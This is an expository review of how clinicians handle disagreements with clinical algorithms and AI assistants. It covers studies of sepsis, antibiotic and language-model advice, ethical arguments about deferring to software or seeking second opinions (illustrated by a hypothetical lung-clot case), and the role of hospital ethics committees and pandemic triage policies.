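Between April and August 2024, 42 UK clinicians from 23 hospitals each judged 12 such cases. They had the patient's data and the national guidance on switching for every case, and for some they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from software that applied guideline rules. The advice made little difference in most cases, but across all 504 decisions, clinicians were less likely to switch patients to tablets when they had it.

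The clearest change came in a case where both tools advised against switching. Most clinicians who didn't see the advice chose to switch, and most who saw it did not. The advice matched what the patient's own doctors had done, but those doctors weren't necessarily right. Because the two tools agreed, the result doesn't show how clinicians would have responded to the AI alone.

When the AI's recommendation was wrong, clinicians often kept to their own decision. This result is more encouraging than those of the mammography and language-model experiments described earlier, although clinicians in this study also had familiar guidance beside the AI's advice. They opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time. Half disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, so asking clinicians whether they rely on advice may be a poor way to find out.

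The consequences of switching a patient from an antibiotic drip to tablets too early or too late are usually easier to manage than those of a mistake in sepsis. Another day on the drip carries some risk of infection at the needle site and may delay discharge. Tablets given too early may fail to control the infection, but a doctor who sees the patient getting worse can restart the drip. If the patient is vomiting and can't keep tablets down, she can therefore override advice to switch today and reconsider tomorrow.

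Treatment advice on other decisions has been studied in practice. The kidney-disease alert in US primary care, for instance, led doctors to sign more of the recommended orders, but antibiotic advice may not have an effect of the same size.

### Language-model assistants

Language models do well on written tests. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* describes research in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 outperformed physicians on six reasoning tasks. Thomas Buckley, one of the researchers, called for clinical trials to find out what such models can do in actual care. The few field results so far suggest that how clinicians use a model's advice can matter as much as the quality of the advice.

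At Penda Health in Kenya, version 2.0 of AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Clinicians at least partly followed its advice on 768 of the 1,000 red alerts that Agweyu and colleagues' panel reviewed, but doctors in Riyadh overrode 95% of their medication alerts. The Kenyan alerts were specific to the patient's visit and appeared only for serious problems, which may explain some of the difference.

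The 573 partly followed outputs are the hardest to judge. One output might recommend testing a feverish child for malaria, stopping an antibiotic and arranging a visit in two days. A clinician who does everything except stop the antibiotic has overridden one of the three recommendations. She might have a good reason, such as pus in the child's ear that she hadn't typed into the notes. A reviewer has to assess the antibiotic decision separately, because a verdict on the whole output would also cover two decisions that nobody disputes.

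A more recent study found that doctors may stop looking at an AI assistant's output. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, an assistant built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. The evaluation compared a unit that had the assistant with a parallel unit that did not, and included 1,138 patients across both. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

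The assistant made no measurable difference to how long patients stayed, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with it, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.077). Use fell from 68% to 30%, and the odds that a physician would open the assistant fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

Yesil says that use fell over the study period and attributes this to fatigue during shifts, but a decline over four weeks is different from a decline within a shift. The first could mean that the novelty wore off. The hourly effect is large enough to produce a similar fall in a single shift. If a doctor opened the assistant for 68% of patients at the start, a 28% drop in the odds each hour would bring her to about 29% after five hours. Fatigue is one likely cause, but departments also get busier, and patients who arrive late in a shift may need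 different care.

Doctors who left these outputs unopened were not overriding them, and training doctors to judge advice better won't help if they don't open it. Penda Health's version 2.0 ran without a click, which avoids that problem but adds interruptions, and too many would bring back alert fatigue. The SHAKED physicians had about three times the odds of using the assistant when a radiology consultation was involved, so they may have skipped it mainly when they expected little from it.

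The safety figures are reassuring, but with 99 of 100 outputs appropriate, the true rate could be as low as about 95%, and an appropriate output may only repeat what the doctor had already decided. Because the evaluation assigned the assistant to a whole unit, differences in staff or patients between the two units could also have hidden a small effect. The results for GPT-4o and SHAKED show how clinicians responded to those particular products. Newer models may give better advice that busier doctors still don't read.

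### How the setting changes the decision

A doctor might reasonably need different evidence to override each of these tools, because the decisions differ in how much time she has to make them and what happens if she is wrong.

| Setting | Time to decide | Cost of wrongly rejecting the advice | Cost of wrongly following it | When the truth emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Minutes to a few hours | Late treatment, possibly death | Needless tests and antibiotics | Hours to days, sometimes never |
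| Clot flagged on a scan | Minutes to hours | A dangerous clot goes untreated | Blood thinners and a risk of bleeding | Often within minutes, from another reader |
| Advice to switch to tablets | Usually a day | More time on a drip | The infection may return | Days |
| Language-model advice in a clinic | The length of a visit | A missed diagnosis or a harmful drug | Needless tests or treatment | Days to weeks, if the patient returns |

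With sepsis, doctors have little time and a missed case can be fatal, so a doctor who dismisses an alert should normally set a time to recheck the patient. Writing "Not septic, repeat observations at 4 p.m." is much safer than dismissing the alert with no planned recheck. The recheck also lets the doctor act on evidence that didn't exist when the alert fired.

A clinician can demand stronger evidence before rejecting an algorithm's scan finding, because a colleague can often settle the question before treatment has to begin. If no second reader is available and the patient is unstable, she has to decide without that help, much as she does with a sepsis alert.

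Feedback on overrides is slowest in the clinic. If a clinician in Nairobi rejects a red alert and sends a child home, she may never learn whether she was right, because satisfied parents have no reason to return and dissatisfied ones may go elsewhere. A phone call two days later would protect the child and help the clinician assess her own judgment.

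## Deciding what to do when clinician and algorithm still disagree

A doctor may check the software's inputs, weigh her additional evidence and still disagree with its recommendation. Ethicists have proposed three answers: she should defer to the algorithm, make the final decision herself, or ask another physician. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests all three on a hypothetical case and finds that none handles it well.

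### The lung-clot case

A 75-year-old patient comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor lung artery. A full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners) would stop the clot from growing and new ones from forming, but could cause another serious bleed.

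Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, uses PE-TER, an imaginary program that performs about as well as clinicians do. PE-TER recommends the full dose. Dr. Parker would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely, because the patient looks stable and is worried about blood thinners after a bad experience with them.

Neither choice is obviously a mistake. Pozzi and colleagues cite a death rate of up to 30% for untreated lung clots, but that figure is for clots in general, and small ones may not need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

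### Deferring to the algorithm

The argument for deferring is that a doctor has a duty to form her opinion on the best grounds available. If an algorithm performs better than she does on cases like this one, its conclusion is better grounded than hers, and she should adopt it. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch make this argument in a 2021 article that Pozzi and colleagues quote. They allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the advice, but she has to justify doing so. They are also uneasy about their conclusion, because they think a doctor who defers "will end up violating central tenets of patient-centered medicine".

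In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) discuss a dermatologist who disagrees with an algorithm about a skin lesion when both are similarly confident. She can't see how the algorithm reached its answer, so she doesn't know how far to revise her own. They suggest that deferring would seem reasonable, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts' opinions. Pozzi and colleagues count this as a version of the deference view. That seems a little unfair, because Grote and Berens mainly claim that these algorithms involve trade-offs, in ethics and in what clinicians can know, and do not straightforwardly improve decisions.

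An algorithm that reproduced the majority verdict of several experts could be more accurate than any one of them. If three dermatologists are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. But dermatologists looking at the same poor photograph tend to make the same mistake, and an algorithm reproduces their verdicts imperfectly.

Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is, and that accuracy alone doesn't make software an authority on a particular patient. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's word is a reason to disregard other evidence. Dr. Parker can't treat PE-TER's output that way, because she may have evidence it lacks. She also owes the patient a better explanation than "the software recommended it."

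These objections apply to automatic deference, but a doctor can give an algorithm a lot of weight without always deferring to it. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, argue that ignoring a well-validated model out of a preference for one's own experience can itself wrong the patient. They recommend "calibrated reliance", in which a model's influence grows with the evidence that it is accurate in other hospitals, in the patient's own group and for the decision at hand. This is more defensible than automatic deference, and it fits the evidence that clinicians' decisions to override an algorithm often turn out worse than following it would have.

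In the lung-clot case, deferring means giving the full dose. Whether that is reasonable depends on how PE-TER handled the earlier bleed, and the case description is inconsistent about this. PE-TER is supposed to tailor its advice to patients with a high bleeding risk, yet at one point it is described as comparing this patient with people who are stable and "overall healthy". If it did make that comparison, Dr. Parker has found a fault and shouldn't defer. If it properly accounted for the bleed and the kidney disease, her case for monitoring is weaker, because it then rests on how the patient looks and what the patient wants.

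### Leaving the last word to the clinician

Those who want the clinician to decide usually argue that someone must answer for a medical decision, and only a moral agent can do that. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adopts the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's view that a moral agent understands moral norms, acts consciously and assumes responsibility. Software does none of these things, so the clinician remains accountable, and it would be unfair to hold her accountable for a decision she had no power to change.

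Guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association supports letting clinicians override algorithms, and so do many of the people affected. In the interview study *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, several cardiologists and patients said that professionals should always check the software's output and overrule it when necessary.

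Pozzi and colleagues point out that a right to override an algorithm "when necessary" doesn't establish when a doctor should use it, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could reject good advice and still comply with the guidance. Some cardiologists in the interview study said they would rely on the software if it confirmed what they already thought, which would make it useless as a check on their judgment. Leivaditis and colleagues think that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a strongly validated system without a defensible reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

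Pozzi and colleagues use the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, to show that overriding can be dangerous. Staff there overrode a computerised safety system, and five people were seriously injured. Pozzi and colleagues concede that few similar incidents with medical AI have been documented. The comparison is also weak because a safety system that halts a ride is more like a hard stop on a dangerous prescription than like a treatment recommendation.

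A doctor may also have the formal authority to override an algorithm but little freedom to do so in practice. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Accepting the output takes less effort, even if it leads to a biopsy the patient doesn't need.

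Pozzi and colleagues also complain that overruling is all or nothing. In their example, Dr. Parker might see PE-TER's advice, reconsider, and choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise. But the guidance they quote doesn't stop a doctor with the final say from adopting part of the advice, as clinicians in Kenya did with most of their red alerts. In the lung-clot case, the clinician's authority settles who decides but doesn't help them judge whether monitoring is the right choice.

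### Asking another physician

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) makes the most specific proposal. When two physicians disagree about a diagnosis, each has reason to be less confident, and the physician in charge must justify her final decision. She can do so because the two can exchange reasons. One may point out a shadow the other missed, or they may agree that they need another test.

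Kempt and Nagel argue that a clinician can't talk through a disagreement with software as she could with a colleague. The software doesn't respond to her reasons, and tools that explain its output give her material to interpret, whereas a colleague can tell her why he reached his diagnosis. She must either accept a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to say where it went wrong. They compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. However good his record, she shouldn't simply adopt his answer.

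Their "rule of disagreement" requires the physician in charge to get a second opinion from another physician if the software contradicts the initial diagnosis. If the software agrees, she needs to do nothing more. They make an exception for places without doctors, where the need for any diagnosis outweighs worries about responsibility.

An example shows how the rule can help. Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, while the algorithm gets either 90 or 95 right. A second doctor is as accurate as the first, and all three make their mistakes independently.

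| Response to disagreement | Right answers if the algorithm gets 90 right | Right answers if it gets 95 right |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor always keeps her own answer | 80 | 80 |
| The doctor always defers | 90 | 95 |
| A second physician decides | 93 | 94 |

With the 90% algorithm, consulting the second physician is worthwhile, although she has to review 26 cases. With the 95% algorithm, deferring to the algorithm does slightly better, because it is right about 54% of the time even when both physicians oppose it. The rule of disagreement is therefore most useful when the software is good but not far better than the doctors. The table also overstates the second physician's value, because two doctors trained in the same way and reading the same scan will share some mistakes.

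Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the other half of the rule, which lets agreement pass without further checks. A doctor and an algorithm can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Jongsma and Sand argue that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, so a consistent rule would require another physician in every case, and the software would save no time. Sánchez similarly endorses advice that clinicians should be able to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting one.

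Agreement can mislead, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs as much scrutiny as a disagreement. In the example with the 90% algorithm, the doctor is wrong in 18 of the 26 disagreements and in only 2 of the 74 agreements, so a second physician's time is much better spent on the disagreements. If the doctor and the algorithm tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on a wrong answer more often, and agreements will need more checking. A hospital could estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of agreements to a second physician.

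The rule also requires the physician to commit to a diagnosis before she sees the software's answer. In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel recognise that a physician might look at the machine's diagnosis first and adjust her own to fit. To prevent this, they suggest relying on professional ethics and on software that responds only after she has given her diagnosis. But committing first may lead to worse decisions. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw it first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI scored 87% on its own, so these results apply to a strong assistant. Seeing a weaker one's answer first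 could easily do harm.

In the lung clot case, Pozzi and colleagues object that finding another physician could delay urgent treatment, and that this physician might suggest a third option. The first objection isn't very strong here, because Dr. Parker intends to monitor the patient anyway and a phone call takes minutes. The second is better, because the rule was made for diagnoses, and here everyone agrees on the diagnosis. A second physician who prefers a short course of treatment hasn't shown that either of the others is wrong.

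Asking a whole group doesn't remove this problem. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in tumour boards (meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment), reports that boards have overruled AI for good reasons that the AI had no data on, such as other illnesses, earlier side effects and the patient's wishes. But the review also notes that different boards often disagree, so a board's verdict isn't proof that the AI was wrong.

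### What the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues propose identifying the kind of disagreement before trying to resolve it. They distinguish disagreements over evidence, over how much weight the evidence deserves, and over values.

| Subject | How it could arise with the lung clot | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | PE-TER has the scan but doesn't know how stable the patient looks | Enter the missing facts and rerun it, or get more evidence |
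| Weight | Both take account of the earlier bleed but expect different risks of another | Compare the risk estimates, and ask a specialist in bleeding disorders |
| Values | Both expect the same risks but differ on whether a clot or a bleed is worse | Ask the patient |

Disagreements over evidence or its weight affect the estimated probability of an outcome, while disagreements over values affect the treatment threshold. A disagreement about values can be easy to miss because both recommendations can seem cautious. PE-TER's advice guards against a clot, and Dr. Parker's plan guards against a bleed.

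Two parties can also agree on the treatment for different reasons, or agree on the evidence and still recommend different treatments. Software often shows only its recommendation, which makes disagreements hard to explain. If PE-TER displays only "full-dose anticoagulation", Dr. Parker can't tell whether it predicts few bleeds or gives them less weight than she does. If it also displayed its estimated risk of a clot and a bleed under each option, she could quickly find the source of the disagreement.

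### Whether one protocol could cover every case

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have a standard protocol for all disagreements. They argue that the sources of disagreement are too varied and that both sides may be right for different reasons, or both wrong. Their argument is convincing against a protocol that always favors the software or always favors the doctor, because neither rule would suit both a disagreement over a blurred scan and one over treating a patient who dreads bleeding.

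This argument is less convincing against a protocol that sets out a procedure. A junior doctor at 3 a.m. needs to know whom to call, how long she can wait and who decides if nobody answers. Hospitals can settle these questions in advance without deciding the treatment. Leaving them to each doctor's discretion also risks the inconsistency that made unaided clinicians do worse than simple rules. Pozzi and colleagues themselves list possible responses, including reconsidering the judgment, gathering evidence, repeating a test, changing the dose and referring the patient to another specialist. Putting these responses in order and adding time limits would produce most of a protocol.

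The design proposal *CURE-AI* shows how a rigid rule can go wrong. When AI advice conflicts with a hospital's standard protocol, the system passes the conflict to a clinical supervisor if a calculated risk exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise it suppresses the AI's advice. This spares doctors trivial disputes, but if the system underestimates the risk, it could hide a disagreement that a doctor would have wanted to see.

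Fixed rules work better for narrow questions that have a right answer. A hospital could reasonably require a second radiologist to read a scan whenever the software and the first radiologist disagree about whether it shows a clot. What to do about a small clot in a patient who has bled before is a broader question with no single right answer, so a rule should prescribe only how to approach the decision.

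### Choosing what to do in the time available

Dr. Parker could start by checking whether PE-TER had the patient's history of bleeding and current kidney results. If it didn't, she can correct the record and run PE-TER again. She could also ask a radiologist to reread the scan, since small clots are easy to misread. Another option is an ultrasound of the legs to look for more clots that might travel to the lungs. Finding any would be a strong reason to treat, and she might then accept PE-TER's recommendation. As with the sepsis test, the ultrasound is worth ordering only if its result could change the plan.

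Urgency rules out some of these steps. If the patient's blood pressure were falling, there would be no time for an ultrasound, and the case for immediate treatment would be much stronger anyway. A stable patient can wait an hour for a radiologist. Often a doctor can act and gather evidence at the same time, for example by calling a colleague while a nurse watches the patient's breathing and pulse.

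Reversibility also matters. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that the ethical burden grows as AI has more influence on a decision and as the consequences become harder to undo. For software used during surgery, they ask whether the surgeon could notice a failure, stop the system and rescue the patient in time. The same questions are useful for drugs. Some blood thinners given through a drip wear off within hours, so Dr. Parker could start one and stop it. But she couldn't undo a brain bleed by stopping the drug, or a fatal clot by starting treatment later. She has to compare how reversible the harms of treating and not treating are, not just how easily she can stop the drug.

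A decision to withdraw life support needs the most caution. If doctors reduce treatment because a model predicts death, the patient may die as a result and the prediction will look correct. Leivaditis and colleagues therefore say that a predicted risk of death should inform such a decision but never be its only basis. If the doctor and the model disagree about withdrawal, there is usually good reason to continue treatment while others review the case.

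A compromise between two reasonable treatments can be worse than either, even if it looks natural. Pozzi and colleagues speak well of an intermediate treatment, the short course of blood thinners, because it takes PE-TER's advice into account. The following numbers are invented, on the assumption that most bleeds happen early in treatment.

| Choice for 1,000 patients | Serious clots | Serious bleeds | Total harm if equally bad | Total harm if a clot is twice as bad |
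|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Short course | 22 | 30 | 52 | 74 |
| Full dose | 10 | 35 | 45 | 55 |

Here the short course exposes patients to most of the bleeding risk without most of the protection, and it is the worst choice in both columns. With other numbers it could be the best. A doctor should choose it because she expects it to work well for the patient, not as a compromise between her view and the software's.

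If time runs out or further steps couldn't change the plan, the doctor has to make a decision despite the disagreement. She can still limit the harm if she is wrong. For example, Dr. Parker could monitor the patient and plan to start treatment if the patient's pulse quickens or oxygen level drops.

### Values built into the recommendation

In the table, monitoring is best if a clot and a bleed are equally bad, and the full dose is best if a clot is twice as bad as a bleed. Software that recommends a treatment has to weigh these harms against each other, and the doctor and patient may not know what weights it uses.

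*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examines IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. McDougall argues that if the value judgments in such a system are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient. She wants "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's goals. For instance, a patient could tell the program how she feels about living longer with worse side effects before it ranks her options.

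It matters whose judgments the software contains. Zhang and Zhang (2023) report in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* that Watson's recommendations came from a few experts in each type of cancer, and that it was trained on hypothetical patients. Those experts' attitudes to side effects could easily have shaped the rankings.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, revisit the debate that McDougall's article started with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. A doctor and patient can apply the patient's values after the software gives its advice if they see all the options and understand the ranking, but the ranking can influence which treatments they discuss at all. This weakens the obvious reply to McDougall that software only advises. Leivaditis and colleagues make a similar point about risk scores, which can become a veto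 when "high risk" comes to mean "not a candidate" without anyone explicitly making that judgment.

McDougall's argument also applies to doctors. Dr. Parker may prefer monitoring because she once saw a patient bleed to death, in which case her recommendation would reflect her own fears as much as the patient's. Overriding software to respect a patient's values is justified only if somebody has asked the patient what those values are.

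### What to tell the patient and what to ask

Pozzi and colleagues argue that Dr. Parker must tell the patient about the clot even if she decides not to treat it. She should also explain that the software recommended blood thinners, that she disagrees, and why. She might say, "The program we use suggests a full dose of blood thinners. I'm more worried about another bleed, because you had one before and this clot is small. If we wait, I'll need to keep a close eye on you."

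In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) says that patients are entitled to know when an AI system plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, but don't need to understand how it works. She warns that too much detail about a model's design or error margins can make the decision harder to understand. An exception is a known weakness that affects the patient, such as lower accuracy in the patient's group. Doctors' legal duty to disclose is a separate matter.

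Telling the patient about the disagreement doesn't make a poor decision acceptable. Dr. Parker could describe the disagreement perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, urge ethicists to separate respect for patients' autonomy from the duties to benefit them and treat them fairly.

For the same reason, she shouldn't ask the patient to decide whether she or PE-TER is right about the risk. Whether a shadow on a scan is a clot doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the patient has neither the training nor the data to judge it. A patient who is asked "Do you trust me or the computer?" will probably answer based on how they feel about doctors or computers. She would also be making the patient responsible for a medical judgment they came to her for help with.

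The patient can contribute facts, though, such as how severe the earlier bleed was and whether they were taking other drugs at the time. The patient can also say which outcome would be worse, and this sometimes makes the disagreement irrelevant to the decision. Suppose PE-TER puts the risk of a dangerous clot without treatment at 3% and Dr. Parker puts it at 1%. If the patient would accept blood thinners only for a risk above 4%, monitoring is the right choice on either estimate, and if they would accept them for any risk above 0.5%, treatment is.

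The dispute matters only if the patient's threshold lies between 1% and 3%. In that case the clinicians should try to narrow the range, perhaps with the ultrasound or a specialist's opinion. If they can't, Dr. Parker should tell the patient that the risk is between 1 and 3 in 100, say which option she recommends, and let the patient accept or refuse it.

A patient who remains doubtful can ask to see another physician. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2022) argues that patients have a right to do so when AI has been involved in their diagnosis. If the patient and the clinicians agree about the risks but not about what to do, another reading of the scan is unlikely to help, and they may want to involve the hospital's ethics committee.

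## What hospital ethics committees do in these disputes

If Dr. Parker and her patient agree about the risks of the lung clot but not about what to do, either of them can usually ask the hospital's ethics committee for help. An ethics committee advises on ethically disputed cases, educates staff and helps write policy. No federal law requires hospitals to have one. According to *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2016), only 1% of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, but in 2007 a national survey found a formal consultation process in every hospital with more than 400 beds.

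### Three functions and little formal power

In a case consultation, the committee helps staff, patients and families with a decision about a particular patient. It also teaches staff about ethics and reviews hospital policies, partly so that fewer conflicts need a consultation. Policy work may matter most in disputes over algorithms, because a clear rule about who can admit a patient despite a poor mortality score means staff don't have to argue about it overnight.

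One consultant or a small team usually handles a case and may take a difficult one to the full committee, which includes clinicians, lawyers, administrators and often members of the public. Seres (2016), in *Consequences for Patients and Their Loved Ones When Physicians Refuse to Participate*, argues that anyone involved in a patient's care should be able to request a consultation and that nobody should be able to block one. In the fictional case he discusses, a senior oncologist refuses to appear before the committee. Seres thinks the oncologist may have refused because being summoned feels like a punishment. He would send a colleague the oncologist knows to talk to him alone.

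Under the AMA's *Ethics Consultations* (2022), part of its code of medical ethics, consultants advise and educate. Nobody has to accept their recommendation, although a doctor who rejects it should explain why. A consultation is like decision support in that the doctor receives advice about her patient and can override it if she has a reason.

Advice can still be very influential. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* describes interviews with 31 clinical ethicists in 2021. Some received hundreds of requests a year, and clinicians, administrators and lawyers deferred to them. Others received very few and struggled to get anyone to follow their recommendations.

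### From request to written recommendation

The National Center for Ethics in Health Care, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), developed a standard method for ethics consultations at the VA's approximately 150 medical centres. The method, CASES, is named after its five steps: clarify, assemble, synthesize, explain and support.

The consultant starts by clarifying the request. PALTmed, an association for clinicians in long-term care, advises checking whether the problem is an ethical dilemma or should be handled elsewhere. If it is an ethical dilemma, the consultant writes down the ethics question. The VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Sample* (2007), completed for a 72-year-old man in intensive care, provides a format for the question, which begins with "Given", states the uncertainty or conflict about values, and then asks what would be justifiable. The sample also records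 whether someone has notified the doctor in charge. The AMA says the consultant should also tell the patient about the request and seek the patient's agreement to take part.

The consultant then assembles the medical facts, the preferences of the patient and others, and relevant ethical guidance. She applies the guidance to the facts, sometimes after a formal meeting. The VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008) requires an ethical analysis and has a space for her to name the person who should make the decision and explain why. She explains her conclusions to those involved and records them in the patient's notes. She then follows up and looks for problems that could recur.

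The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities sets standards for ethics consultation in its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. According to the review draft of the third edition, consultants most often recommend a next step, such as phoning the patient's daughter or assessing whether the patient can make decisions. They should recommend against an unethical plan, but if several plans are acceptable, they should be careful about picking one, because they could be imposing their own values.

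Some consultations have to take place within minutes. In a case published in the AMA Journal of Ethics, an unconscious man arrives at an emergency department after an overdose, with a do-not-resuscitate order and a letter defending rational suicide. The ethics committee's director, relying on an old psychiatric assessment, advises by phone that the doctor may withhold a breathing tube, and the man dies half an hour later. His daughter then arrives with newer evidence. She explains that he had seemed depressed since his brother died two months earlier.

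Jeremy Simon, who comments on the case, calls a consultation an emergency only if important information is missing, an option will soon disappear, and every choice is irreversible. This test is also useful in disputes over algorithms. If one option is reversible, the doctor can often choose it for now and give the consultant time to gather evidence.

### Which disputes belong elsewhere

When a dispute stems from a wrong weight or an outdated blood test, the clinician should correct the data and run the software again rather than refer the case to the ethics committee. Many other disputes about algorithms need to go to a different hospital body.

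| Dispute | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The software keeps reading old test results, or underestimates risk in one group of patients | AI governance committee |
| An alert warns against a drug combination that most patients tolerate | Medication-safety committee |
| A doctor repeatedly dismisses correct alerts without reading them | Peer review |
| Researchers want to randomise patients to an untested model | Research ethics board |
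| A doctor wants to know whether she could be sued | The hospital's lawyers |
| A patient, family or clinician disputes whose values should set the treatment threshold | Ethics committee |

The AI governance committee approves, monitors and withdraws algorithms, so it needs people who can measure calibration. An ethics committee can help it decide whether a difference in accuracy between groups is acceptable, but somebody has to measure that difference first.

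Peer review assesses the quality of a clinician's work, which an ethics consultation should not do. In Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful*, Ann Heesters of University Health Network says violations of professional standards should go to the legal, medical affairs or human resources department. If doctors thought a consultation could lead to discipline, they would have good reason to avoid one.

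Some disputes belong before both the governance committee and the ethics committee. A family may object to a mortality score both because it counts dependence on a wheelchair as a sign of poor health and because the hospital uses it to ration care. The governance committee can test whether wheelchair use predicts death, while the ethics committee considers whether the hospital should ration care this way. The National Center for Ethics in Health Care warns that such bodies often work in isolation and so miss recurring problems.

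### What committees have published about algorithms

There seems to be no published ethics consultation about overriding an algorithm. Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and his colleagues searched for consultations involving AI and found none. In Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, Collins says that his institutions have had none, despite using a fair number of AI systems. He adds that the issues may be arising without reaching a consultation. No ethics committee appears to have published a policy on when to follow or override an algorithm. ASBH's draft list of typical concerns includes resource allocation and end-of-life decisions but not software.

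Collins and colleagues invented three cases. In one, a doctor disagrees with a tool that rates her patient at high risk of suicide and recommends holding him in a psychiatric unit. She is responsible for the decision and worries about liability. An ethics consultant could help her weigh the patient's freedom against his safety, but a psychiatrist is better placed to judge how likely he is to harm himself.

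In another case, two physicians disagree about a diagnosis, and the AI's output matches one physician's diagnosis. Collins asks whether the AI should break the tie. The answer depends mainly on evidence about how accurate the AI is and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as that physician, and an ethics committee has no special knowledge of either.

The remaining case suits a committee better. A patient with advanced cancer wants to live until a particular time, and an AI recommends an uncommon chemotherapy for reasons nobody can explain. The oncologist must decide whether to offer it. She should first look for independent evidence that it works. If she finds little, she needs to consider how to describe it honestly to someone who may be desperate to take it.

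Some proposals address how to handle these disputes, but they don't describe what hospitals do now. The bioethicist Kenneth Iserson suggests to Kusterbeck that a hospital could sort disputes by how confident the clinician and the AI are, then have another clinician or a different AI program review the result. The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Organizations Need Technology Ethics Committees* recommends separate committees for new technology. These could bring in useful expertise, but a hospital that already has an AI governance committee might do better to add an ethicist to it than to create another committee.

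### Triage scores and appeals in the pandemic

The closest documented practice comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when US states and hospitals wrote crisis standards of care, rules for allocating ventilators and intensive care beds when there are too few. Many used SOFA, a score that measures how badly six organ systems are failing, to help rank patients. A widely copied model policy from the University of Pittsburgh assigned the ranking to a triage team, so that bedside doctors would not have to choose between their own patients and someone else's.

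Under the policy, doctors and families could appeal an initial decision only by claiming that the team had miscalculated the priority score, for example by using a wrong laboratory value. A daughter's account of how fit her father had been was not grounds for such an appeal. If the team decided to take a ventilator away from a patient already using it, doctors and families could appeal on wider grounds to a separate review committee, but they still could not object to the ranking system itself.

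This strictness makes sense when beds have run out, because an exception for one patient takes a bed from another. It also prevents families who argue well from gaining an advantage. But when beds are free, an exception doesn't displace anyone, so there is much less reason to exclude additional evidence.

In March 2020, NICE advised doctors in England to use the Clinical Frailty Scale when considering patients for critical care. The scale treats needing help with everyday tasks as a sign of frailty, but a young woman with cerebral palsy may have needed such help all her life and be otherwise healthy. After disability groups objected, NICE quickly amended the advice to say that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and should assess them individually instead. Writing this exception into the rules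 was better than relying on each doctor to notice the problem during a crisis.

These policies are better evidence of how institutions designed exceptions than of how well the exceptions worked. Few hospitals reported formally using such rules to withhold ventilators, so little is known about who appealed or how their patients fared.

### Mortality predictions and an intensive care case

Mortality predictions are already in routine use, often to identify patients who might want to discuss end-of-life care. Kathryn Huber, Matthew DeCamp and colleagues interviewed 45 palliative care providers at four academic medical centres about these tools. Kusterbeck reports that the providers generally saw them as a form of screening. The researchers concluded that use of the tools should be evidence-based, consider what else staff could be doing, distribute burdens and benefits fairly, and respect patients'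 dignity.

Like a positive screening test, which normally leads to a closer look, a high mortality score can prompt a conversation with the patient, but it is a much weaker basis for refusing treatment. DeCamp also asks whether everyone with access to the record should see the score or only the palliative care team, since a busy doctor elsewhere in the hospital might treat it as a final judgment.

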